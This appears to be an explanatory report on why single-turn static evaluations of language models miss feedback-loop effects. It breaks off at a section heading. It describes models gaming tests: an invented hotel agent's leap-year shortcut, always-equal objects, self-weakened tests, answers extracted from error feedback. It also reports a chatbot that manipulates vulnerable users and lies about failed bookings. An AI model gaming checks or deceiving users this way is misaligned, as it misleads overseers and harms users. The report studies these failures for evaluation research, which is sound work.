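# Why single-turn static evaluations miss feedback-loop effects

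## Static tests, feedback loops and the terms used to describe them

A static evaluation of a language model is a test whose inputs stay the same whatever the model answers. The evaluator writes questions or tasks in advance, gives them to the model and scores the replies. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluations of earlier language models usually consisted of one prompt, one response and a rule for grading it. Outside the test, a user replies to the model's answers or a computer runs the commands they contain, and the result becomes new input to the model. Since 2024, researchers have objected that some undesirable behaviour appears only after several such exchanges, so static evaluations miss it.

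### How a response from the world reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as integers. Given a sequence of tokens, called its context, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a context turns into probabilities, and the weights do not change in ordinary use. So if a model behaves differently in its tenth reply than in its first, the cause must be the context or the randomness in how the software picks tokens.

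Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a program that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a message instead. Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so an early mistake and the result it produced remain in the model's input. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version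 only when it nears the maximum length that the model can take in.

In an invented example, a hotel asks a coding agent to write a function that counts the nights between arrival and departure for its invoices. The hotel's developer has written twenty tests, each a pair of dates with the correct number of nights. The agent's first program assumes that February always has 28 days, and it passes eighteen tests. The test software reports the two failures. The program counts one night instead of two for a stay from 28 February to 1 March 2024, and 365 instead of 366 for a stay from 1 January 2020 to 1 January 2021.

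With that report in its context, the agent tries again. It might add the correct calendar rule, or it might take a shortcut and add one night to every stay that begins in a leap year. The shortcut fixes both failures, and if none of the other eighteen tests covers an ordinary stay in a leap year, the new program passes all twenty. But it bills a guest who stayed for a week in May 2024 for eight nights, where the first program would have correctly billed seven.

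A round is one output from the model followed by one response from its environment. A trajectory is the full sequence of outputs and responses in a run. A feedback loop is any arrangement in which the model's outputs affect its later inputs. The hotel's agent is in a feedback loop because the test report depends on the program it submitted, and its next program depends on the report.

### Proxy objectives and reward hacking

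The hotel wants correct invoices, but the agent receives only a count of passed tests. This measurable stand-in is called a proxy objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the score under the true objective minus the score under the proxy. Suppose that the hotel's bookings are mostly short and spread evenly over four years. The first program fails only on stays that span a 29 February, so it bills more than 99% of bookings correctly while passing 90% of the tests, a gap of about +0.09. The shortcut raises the pass rate to 100% but lowers the share of bookings billed correctly to about 75%, a gap of −0.25.

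This pattern is called reward hacking when optimisation shifts a system towards outputs that score well on the proxy but do worse on the real goal. Wang and colleagues tie it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The optimisation is usually training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on a reward for passing tests. One trick the models learned was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds.

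In-context reward hacking occurs when feedback during use leads a model to pursue a proxy objective at the expense of the real goal. This happens without training, so the model's weights don't change. If the hotel closed the session and started a new one with the same request, the model would be the same as before, with no memory of the shortcut.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a real case similar to the invented one in *COBALT*, a paper on training models to write code over several attempts. They planted wrong answers in some of the tests that supply the feedback. In one example, the model's first program was correct. It passed all sixteen hidden tests, which the model never saw, and failed only the two visible tests with wrong answers. After the software reported one of those failures, the model rewrote its program to satisfy the wrong test, and the new version failed most of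 the hidden tests. The hotel's tests are correct but too few, while the feedback here was false, but in both cases the damage happened after the first answer.

Feedback can also reveal the answers to a test. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents, reports a case from a trial version of a fluid dynamics problem. The agent had to predict a set of hidden numbers, and after every submission it received the size of its error on each one. An error of 3 on a guess of 10 means that the answer is 7 or 13, and a second guess shows which. Over more than 400 submissions, an agent worked out the hidden answers in roughly this way, put them in a table and scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission that used physics scored 0.165. The designers changed or dropped the tasks where they found such problems. An agent with a single submission could not have done this, because it would have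 had no feedback to use.

Sometimes the drift is much less dramatic. *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (2026) concerns models that write tests for existing software, run them and repair the ones that fail. The models tended to weaken their own tests, for instance by replacing a check that a result equals the right value with a check that a result exists.

The term in-context reward hacking comes from a 2024 paper by Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt. Hu and colleagues credit that paper with showing that feedback loops can induce reward hacking without any change to the weights. Pan and colleagues also criticised static evaluations for missing such effects. McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024) provide further evidence in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. They let several OpenAI models reflect on their earlier attempts at a task and try again, and found that this could bring out rare ways of gaming the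 task that the models might not show on their first try.

Others have since repeated the complaint. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, rests on the view that harm can build up from steps that each look reasonable, and that existing safety benchmarks are not designed to catch this. Wang and colleagues call static benchmarks insufficient against reward hacking. People who make this complaint are often presenting a new benchmark or framework, so the number of them is weak evidence for it. Comparing what different kinds of evaluation would record is a better test.

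### Four ways to test the coding agent

In a single-turn test, the evaluator gives the agent the hotel's request, takes the first program and runs the twenty tests on it. The record consists of a program with a leap-year bug and a score of 18 out of 20. This is useful for judging how well the agent writes code at the first attempt. But an agent that would go on to fix the calendar rule and an agent that would go on to take the shortcut leave the same record, and the formal argument against static tests starts from this fact. Running the test a thousand times would not distinguish the two agents unless their first programs also differed.

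The evaluator could try to get round this by putting the failures into the prompt. This is a fixed-history test: the model receives a ready-made conversation, and the evaluator scores only the next reply. Here, that conversation would contain the hotel's request, a first program with the February bug and the report of the two failed tests. The shortcut can now show up because the model has to respond to feedback, but the feedback is about a program the model didn't write. The evaluator also has to guess in advance which situations to write out. A model that takes the shortcut only on its fifth attempt, after four failures of its own, will look fine unless the prepared history resembles those failures closely enough.

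In a replay test, the evaluator takes the messages that a user or a test program sent during an earlier run and sends them again in the same order over several rounds, while a new model writes its own replies. This preserves part of the feedback loop, because the new model sees its own earlier programs in its context, but the messages don't respond to those programs. If the earlier model had the February bug and the new one handles leap years correctly, the new model still receives a report that two leap-year tests failed. It may well spoil a correct program by trying to fix a fault that isn't there, much as the model did with the planted wrong answers in *COBALT*. An evaluator who reads only the final score could mistake this for a weakness at date arithmetic.

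In a closed-loop evaluation, the environment responds to the tested model's actions over several rounds. The evaluator runs the twenty tests on each program the agent submits, returns any failures, and lets the agent continue until it passes or runs out of attempts. An agent whose first program is correct receives no failure reports. If an agent takes the shortcut in a later round, it does so in response to its own failures, and the trajectory shows in which round this happened.

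An evaluation that closes the loop must still measure the real goal separately. If the evaluator keeps only the final score on the twenty tests, the shortcut gets 20 out of 20 and looks better than it would have in the single-turn test. Chen and colleagues used hidden tests to measure the real goal in *COBALT*. Hu and colleagues ran each program through a second, stricter checker, and counted it as a hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the ordinary checker and failed the strict one.

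### Why "multi-turn" does not mean "closed-loop"

Many benchmarks carry the label "multi-turn", which says only that the conversation has more than one exchange. It leaves open whether anything in the conversation depends on the tested model. *One Battle After Another* (2025) sorts such benchmarks into those that use stored conversations and score the reply to the last message, those that send a fixed series of user messages, and those in which another language model plays the user. Only a simulated user of this last kind can react. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, went through eight benchmarks, their own included, and marked whether the user or environment responds to the tested model's behaviour. Four did not make it a main aim, among them the widely used MT-Bench and MultiChallenge. The other four did, including τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer deals with a service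 agent. (*TurnFlow* also measures how far the verdicts from scripted, replayed and reactive conversations differ.)

Papers use the word "replay" differently. *TurnFlow* uses it for the design described above, which reuses the old user messages but has the tested model write all its own replies. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing software that decides which model should answer each message, has a "static replay" track in which models answered each recorded message in its original context. In this report's terms, that is a series of fixed-history tests. The platform also has a separate interactive track because, in a conversation, a reply can change what the user asks next.

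Some tests are closed in one channel and scripted in another. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) lists one such benchmark, ToolTalk, where the user's messages are fixed in advance but the model's tool calls are actually executed and their results returned. The hotel's agent could be tested the same way. The test software would actually run the agent's programs, but a scripted client would ask for a discount on long stays in the third message, even if the agent had already supplied one or had just reported that the whole program was broken. This kind of evaluation can show how the agent responds to failed tests, but not how it would deal with a client who has noticed the wrong invoices.

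Conversely, a benchmark with a single user message can contain a long feedback loop. In Bolin's description of Codex, one "turn" lasts from the user's message to the agent's final answer, and the agent might make hundreds of tool calls in between. It is therefore safer to count rounds than turns.

An evaluation can use a fixed list of tasks without being static. Every agent can get the same request from the hotel and the same twenty tests, but the reports will still differ once the programs differ. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks. The share with interactive evaluation rose from 9.5% in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.2% in the same months of 2026. About 95% of the papers in each period used a fixed collection of tasks or starting points, and in 2026 a quarter combined a fixed collection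 with interactive evaluation.

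## The argument that fixed inputs cannot reveal loop behaviour

The hotel's agent took its shortcut only after it received a report of two failed tests, so an evaluation that never supplies such a report cannot reveal the shortcut. Critics of static evaluation generalise from such cases using three premises. First, a model's behaviour depends on its history, meaning everything in its context when it begins a reply. Second, the model's own outputs partly produce that history in use. Third, some harmful behaviour occurs mainly in histories that a fixed set of inputs does not contain. If all three hold, a model can pass a static evaluation and still misbehave in use, however many more inputs of the same kind the evaluator adds.

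### How well the premises hold

History affects a model's behaviour to some degree, but it is an open question whether the histories that arise in ordinary use change it much. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied this with a deliberately easy task. Models were given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each round, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect in the first round, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by round 15.

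To test whether the growing length of the context alone caused this decline, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy in round 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still below its starting level, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models showed the same weakness, but models that reason at length before they answer did not. An evaluator therefore can't assume how strong the effect will be in the next model.

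The second premise holds for any agent that works in a loop, and the loop can continue across sessions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) concerns agents that store records of past tasks and consult them in later ones, while the weights stay fixed. When such an agent acts on a mistaken rule, the record of its actions can lead it to infer the same rule again, even if the software withholds the original rule when the agent draws its lessons.

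The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, the models that weakened their own tests did so after failures, which an evaluation of first drafts would never have shown them. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly describes how, when one model repeatedly revises a text and another repeatedly scores it, the score can keep rising while the real quality falls. Evaluating only the first draft would miss this gap because it opens over several revisions. But the premise is a claim about particular behaviours, and it is false for many of them. For example, a single-turn evaluation can expose a model that writes insecure code at the first attempt.

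### The static score and the deployment rate as averages

Let b(h) be the probability that the model misbehaves in its next reply when its history is h. Someone who writes a static test chooses the histories and also, perhaps without thinking about it, the share Q(h) of the test that each one takes up. The expected score is then

S = Σₕ Q(h) · b(h)

In use, nobody chooses the shares. The model replies, the environment responds, and together they produce the next history. Let Pₜ(h) be the probability that the history in round t is h. Over runs of T rounds, the average share of replies in which the model misbehaves is

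D = (1/T) Σₜ Σₕ Pₜ(h) · b(h)

The same function b appears in both formulas, so only the weights can make S and D differ. If P(h) is the average of Pₜ(h) over the rounds, the gap is

D − S = Σₕ (P(h) − Q(h)) · b(h)

Unless differences happen to cancel out, the gap disappears only if the model misbehaves equally often in all the histories concerned, or if the test contains the same histories as real use in the same proportions. Because b lies between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed the share of the test that the evaluator would have to replace to turn Q into P. If the test and real use have no histories in common, that share is 100%, and the static score puts no limit on the deployment rate.

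The example of the hotel's agent can illustrate this with two histories. After the opening request, the agent never takes a shortcut. After a report of failed tests, it takes one 10% of the time, and it gets only one retry. If its first program fails in 60 of 100 sessions, it writes 160 programs, of which 6 are shortcuts, a rate of just under 4%. A test made up only of opening requests yields 0%. If the evaluator puts failure reports into half of the test's inputs, the score rises to 5%, which is close to the actual rate.

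Another agent might have the same weakness for shortcuts but program better, so that its first attempt fails in only 10 sessions out of 100. It would write 110 programs, one of them a shortcut, which is a rate of about 1%. The same test would still yield 5%, because the evaluator fixed Q in advance even though P changes with the agent.

### Repeated chances, drift and a changing world

For a serious harm, the share of bad replies may matter less than the share of runs in which the harm happens at all. This depends on the per-round rate rₜ, the probability that the behaviour first appears in round t if it has not appeared before. The probability that it appears at least once in T rounds is

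1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_T)

Three different things can push this number above the single-turn rate.

One reason failure becomes more likely over a loop is that the model has more chances to fail. If the failure rate per round stays at p, the probability of at least one failure in T rounds is 1 − (1 − p)^T, which grows with T even though the model's behaviour doesn't change. Sinha and colleagues use the same mathematics to study how long a model can work without error. At a 2% failure rate, the chance of a clean run falls below one half at round 35. An evaluator can calculate this from a single-turn test if the later inputs resemble the opening ones and the rounds are independent.

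The formula assumes that rounds are independent, and it always overestimates the average share of runs with misbehaviour if tasks differ in how often they trigger it. Suppose a model scores 2% because it always misbehaves on one task in fifty and never on the others. If each run spends twenty rounds on one task, 2% of runs will still contain misbehaviour, but the formula predicts 33%.

Drift is a change in the per-round rate as the context fills with the model's own outputs and the responses to them. The planted errors in the running-total task caused drift. A single-turn test measures r₁, which gives no information about r₂ or r₂₀ unless the evaluator assumes some relationship between them.

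Feedback can also work by changing the world around a model. Imagine a chatbot that sees only the latest message, so its own past can't affect its replies. If it flatters people, it may still attract users who want flattery, or encourage a user to propose something more reckless the next day. It would respond to each kind of message as before, but it would get more of the dangerous kind. To predict this, an evaluator would need to know how people react to the chatbot, which a test of its replies alone can't show.

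Extrapolation can go badly wrong, as two hypothetical models illustrate. Model A misbehaves at a rate of 2% in every round. Model B starts at 0% and rises by half a percentage point each round, reaching 9.5% in round 20.

| Rounds | Model A has misbehaved at least once | Model B has misbehaved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 16.6% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 33% | 63% |

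Model B appears safer than the other model in a single-turn test, but it is less safe over 20 rounds. The per-round rates are equal in round 5, but Model B's total does not reach the other model's until round 9, so Model B would also wrongly appear safer in a five-round test.

Extra single-turn samples only make the mistake more convincing. After 1,000 clean first replies from Model B, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its first-round rate is below about 0.3%. Extrapolated to 20 rounds, this gives at most 6%, roughly a tenth of the true figure. The statistics about the first round are fine, and the error lies in treating the other nineteen as copies of it. (Whether real models drift like Model B is an empirical matter, which bears on how many rounds a test should run.)

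### Errors that compound with the length of the task

The problem predates language models. In imitation learning, a system learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions, such as how a driver steers. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that researchers usually trained such systems as if the test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs. But the system's actions affect the inputs it receives next. If the recorded driver always stays in the middle of the lane, the system has no examples of how to return from the edge.

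Suppose the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert visits, and each step of the task carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that over T steps the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because the policy has T opportunities to leave the expert's path, each with a probability of about ε, and leaving can affect every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Once the policy has left, it may be in situations for which it has no examples, and in the worst case it incurs the full penalty at each of those steps.

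With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.1 mistakes per run, but the theorem's upper bound on the extra cost is 10. Doubling the task length doubles the estimate and quadruples the bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the length.

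This is a worst case, however, and a second theorem in the same paper gives a bound that depends on how easily mistakes can be corrected. Let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the learned policy itself reaches, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the remaining task if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If an expert could get back on track within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. So measuring the policy in its own situations gives a much better guarantee only when mistakes are recoverable.

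Ross and colleagues used this idea to build a training method called DAgger. It runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do in the situations the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. They reported that it outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. DAgger closely resembles closed-loop evaluation because it collects its data by letting the policy act.

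Later theory has made the compounding of errors look less inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) replaces the count of errors with a logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it gives the expert's actions less probability. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the paper proves a guarantee that does not worsen with the length of the task. A policy with a low logarithmic loss produces whole trajectories close to the expert's, whereas a policy with a low average error count can still make one early mistake that alters the rest of the trajectory.

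How much of this applies to language models depends largely on whether they recover from their mistakes. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) applies the result of Ross and colleagues directly to LLM agents, where an early mistake changes the situations the agent faces later. *ReflectPO* (2026) offers some support. A small model, Qwen3-8B, made errors in 96% of its runs on τ²-bench and in 79% on another tool-use benchmark. It later recovered from only about 19% of the faulty steps.

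*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports more mixed results. Among 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60% of those where they recovered from every error, 21% of those where they recovered from none, and 18% of those where they recovered from some. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since easier tasks make both recovery and completion more likely. When a run contained a pair of errors, agents recovered from the later one 76% of the time if both were of the same type and 48% of the time if they were not. This suggests that agents can reuse a correction. If so, their history improves their performance, and a static test that ignored it would overstate the problem.

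*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It offers an alternative in which runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. A single average rate, whether from a static test or a closed-loop one, would hide that split.

### Predictions that change what they predict

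In imitation learning, the policy acts in a world whose rules stay the same. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) considers predictions that alter the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default on a loan, the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Their central device is D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. (This D is not the deployment rate D above.) The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The decoupled performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that another model's deployment produces. A static test compiled from an old model's records measures a new model's decoupled performative risk, but the new model's users experience its performative risk. The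 two risks are equal if deployment does not affect the data.

The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, but the same example works for loans. Suppose that 70% of a certain group default when the model has no influence, and that every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds one point to the default rate. A model fitted to the old records forecasts 70%, but once the bank uses it, 72% default. After repeated retraining, the forecast settles at about 72.2%, which matches the default rate it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

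A forecast of 75% has a slightly lower squared error than this one, even though only 72.5% then default. Overstating the risk pushes more people into default, and a more lopsided outcome is easier to predict. A test on fixed records would not show this gain, because the forecast cannot change the recorded outcomes.

The main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. The loss function must be smooth, so that its slope changes only gradually, and strongly convex, so that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount. A small change in the model must also cause only a small change in the data, with a limit that depends on the shape of the loss. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one example, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, and the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1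 forever.

The guarantee does not cover language models because large neural networks do not have strongly convex losses. The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what people experienced before, and it describes retraining between deployments rather than rounds within a conversation. It does show that, for any model, the loss on data produced by other models can differ from the loss on data the model produces itself, even with unlimited data.

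The forecast of 75% is a case of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the distribution of a system's inputs that the system itself causes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses as its main example a news recommender whose designers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. Users can become more predictable as a group if moderate readers leave, or individually if their preferences change.

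The paper contains experiments but no general theorem. In the simplest experiment, a learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of the numbers made the other easier to predict in the next step. With ordinary training, the learner did not exploit this. The researchers then trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. These learners often did guess above 0.5, giving up accuracy now for an easier problem later, although the measure of success was the same. If tested on a fixed list of numbers, such a learner would only have looked a little inaccurate.

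In a simulated news service, the same procedure raised accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of reader. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built this susceptibility into the simulation, so it is not evidence of how much real readers change. They found that a change in the training method can determine whether a system exploits that susceptibility.

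In both papers the system learns from new data, but a language model's weights are fixed while it is in use. The papers' results therefore support the idea of a changing world more than they support any claim about in-context reward hacking.

### Whether the right histories would be enough

A good objection to this argument is that every trajectory is a series of single steps. The formula for the deployment rate contains only b(h), which an evaluator can measure one history at a time. If the test contained the histories of real use in the right proportions, its score would equal the deployment rate. The running-total experiment shows that this approach can work in practice. Sinha and colleagues ran a fixed-history test by planting errors in the models' past answers, and it showed how the models respond to their own mistakes.

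Fixed inputs can sometimes reveal loop behaviour. Once someone has recorded a trajectory in which a model goes wrong, the history up to that point is a fixed input that can trigger the same failure.

It is difficult to obtain that history before the failure occurs. Ross and colleagues note that in their setting the dynamics are unknown and complex, so nobody can calculate which situations a policy will reach, and the only way to sample them is to run it. Sinha and colleagues knew what to look for when they planted errors, because ordinary runs had already shown accuracy falling from round to round. Without such a lead, there are very many histories to search. If each of 20 rounds could go in only three relevantly different ways, there would be about 3.5 billion histories, of which perhaps only a few matter.

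The right histories also depend on the model, as they did for the hotel's two agents. In principle, an evaluator could correct for this by giving more weight to recorded histories that the new model is more likely than the old one to produce, but these weights multiply across replies. If the new model is 1.2 times as likely to write each of 20 recorded replies, that recording counts 38 times. A few recordings soon dominate the estimate, and no weighting can add a reply that the old model never wrote.

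These limits matter less when the new model closely resembles the one that supplied the recordings, which helps explain why developers have had some success with replaying single steps of real conversations. Fixed-history tests are also cheaper and more repeatable for checking whether a known failure has gone away. The argument against static tests is best read as a claim that a clean score on fixed inputs is weak evidence that a model lacks loop behaviour if it differs from the models whose runs supplied those inputs.

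### Targeted manipulation as a hard case

Critics of static tests could cite *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to please simulated users. In each cycle they collected conversations, had another model rate the replies as the user would, and trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones. In one setting, users asked for help with problems such as addiction or anger. Most rated good advice highly, but some, whom the researchers call gameable, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour.

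Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and behave harmfully only towards them, using notes about each user that the software placed in its context. The researchers gave one trained model the same message twice with different notes. The message was from a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The model helped him explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as willing to do so, but advised him to yell more often when they described him as convinced that the chatbot was infallible.

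Standard tests barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and one of toxic language. After training with 2% gameable users, the model's sycophancy scores went from 0.14 to 0.13 and from 0.31 to 0.30, and its toxicity score went from 0.12 to 0.10. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the scores on all three tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

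The static evaluations missed this behaviour mostly because their inputs had poor coverage, not because they lacked a loop. In the setting with 2% gameable users, each conversation was a single exchange, so the harmful reply was the chatbot's first. A single-turn test would have caught it if the inputs had included the right kind of user notes. The benchmarks instead contained quiz questions, requests for comments on poems or arguments, and unfinished sentences. Williams and colleagues also suggest that the tests failed because their inputs did not cover what the model had learned to respond to.

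A feedback loop did produce the behaviour, since the chatbot's replies determined the ratings and the ratings determined its further training. But a behaviour that arises through a loop can still be detected without one, because once training has finished, the tendency is in the weights and one well-chosen input can bring it out.

The same reasoning applies to another of their settings, in which the chatbot learned to lie about bookings. When the booking tool failed with an error the user could not see, the chatbot said the reservation had gone through. The researchers had written the conversation in advance, up to and including the error, so a fixed-history test would have been enough to expose the lie.

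In one follow-up experiment, half of the users were gameable. All users opened with identical messages and the chatbot had no notes about them, so it could tell the two groups apart only by their next message. It behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and about 20% of those with the others. A test of first replies could not have shown this targeting, because the inputs were the same for both groups. An evaluator would need at least a second round, and what the user reveals in it may depend on the chatbot's first reply.

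On balance, the study is stronger evidence for testing with varied users than for closing the loop. A closed-loop evaluation with ordinary simulated users could have missed the manipulation too. If 2% of users are gameable and an evaluator simulates 50 users at random, the sample has a 36% chance of containing no gameable users.

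## Scripted, replayed and reactive tests compared

Researchers can find out how much a static test misses by keeping the task the same and varying how much the test responds to the model. They have done this with self-driving cars, chatbots and coding agents. These experiments measure competence, such as whether a car reaches its destination or a program works. They can support the claim that static tests mismeasure how models perform in a loop, but they are not evidence that feedback leads models to hack rewards. Testing for reward hacking would require tasks in which a model can meet a proxy objective without achieving the real goal.

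### Recorded roads and simulated traffic

In what driving researchers call an open-loop test, the model sees recorded camera images from an expert's drive and is scored on how closely its steering matches the expert's. In a closed-loop test, the model steers a car through a simulator. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models and ran both tests on them. Among the half with the smallest steering errors, the correlation between error and the share of successful trips had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Two of the models had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way.

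Adding recordings from left- and right-facing cameras raised the correlation to 0.77. These views resemble what a car's camera would record after the car had drifted off course, so the fixed inputs now included situations that a model's own mistakes could cause.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of letting a planner drive separately from the effect of letting other cars react to it. A simple learned planner scored 86 out of 100 at predicting the path of a recorded driver. When it had to drive the car itself, it scored 50 among cars that kept to their recorded paths and 54 among cars that reacted to it. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old, which follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, scored 38, 76 and 77 on the same three tests. The prediction test, which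 is open-loop, therefore ranked the two planners in the wrong order. The reacting cars followed similar rules to the old planner, which may have given it an unfair advantage, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out, but it did almost as well among cars that did not react. For these two planners, scores changed much more when the planner's own steering determined where the car went than when other cars also reacted.

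A recording cannot show some qualities of a planner, such as how it trades progress against infractions, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. In the closed-loop test of *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, two planners had nearly equal overall scores, but one drove more aggressively and committed more infractions.

Later work suggests that how well static tests predict closed-loop driving depends heavily on the score used. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 models in more complex simulated towns. Two error measures that had looked promising in 2018 correlated with driving quality at only 0.22 and 0.56, while a new measure that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain reached 0.69. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published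 results and found a rank correlation of 0.90 for a score that checks planned paths for collisions and progress. However, they compared only eight systems, and Aich and colleagues found the same score less predictive than their own. A good static score can apparently predict closed-loop driving fairly well, but researchers needed closed-loop tests to identify which scores are good.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

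Researchers can give a chatbot the same task all at once or spread it over a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two by splitting existing test questions into several messages. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the question was split up than when the model received it all at once.

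The models' best runs became only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task grew a lot. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too much. This happened even though a model could try several times, with the conversation ending as soon as it gave a correct answer.

Splitting a question into pieces also changes its wording, which can itself make answers worse. Laban and colleagues therefore included a control in which the model received all the pieces in a single message. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used the same control for systems that look up documents before they answer. Answer quality was 11.7% lower in conversation on average. For some systems, much of the loss also appeared when all the pieces came in a single message, so an evaluator without the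 control would have wrongly attributed it to the conversation. The lookup method with the best single-turn results also lost the most points in conversation.

The simulated user in these studies barely reacts to the model. It chooses and words the next piece of information to suit the conversation, but the available pieces are the same whatever the model says. The feedback loop works mainly through the model's own replies, which stay in its context. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) isolates this effect in models that answer questions about videos by deleting a model's earlier replies, keeping the user's messages and having the model answer the last one again. Accuracy rose in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, but this recovered only part of the loss. The loss therefore comes partly from the model's own replies and partly from the way the information arrives. A scripted conversation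 can reveal both effects, as long as the tested model writes its own replies.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found large drops in performance with mostly scripted users. These users added details, changed their minds and switched tasks, but always ended up wanting what the original test question asked for. GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics was 99.0% when it received the question directly and 80.5% after six such changes. Results on coding tasks varied widely. GPT 5.5 fell from 86% to 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to 0%, but it tended to run out of tool calls, so its score partly reflects the researchers' limit on them.

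Forgetting explains only part of the lost accuracy. When GPT 5.5 wrote database queries for users who switched tasks, its accuracy was 65%. Adding a full and correct reminder of the user's current wishes to every message raised it to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when given the question alone.

A model's accuracy can fall over a conversation for reasons other than the conversation itself. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% in the first turn to 40% in the tenth, but the number of constraints it had to satisfy also grew from turn to turn, which made the later questions harder.

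### The simulated user in *TurnFlow*

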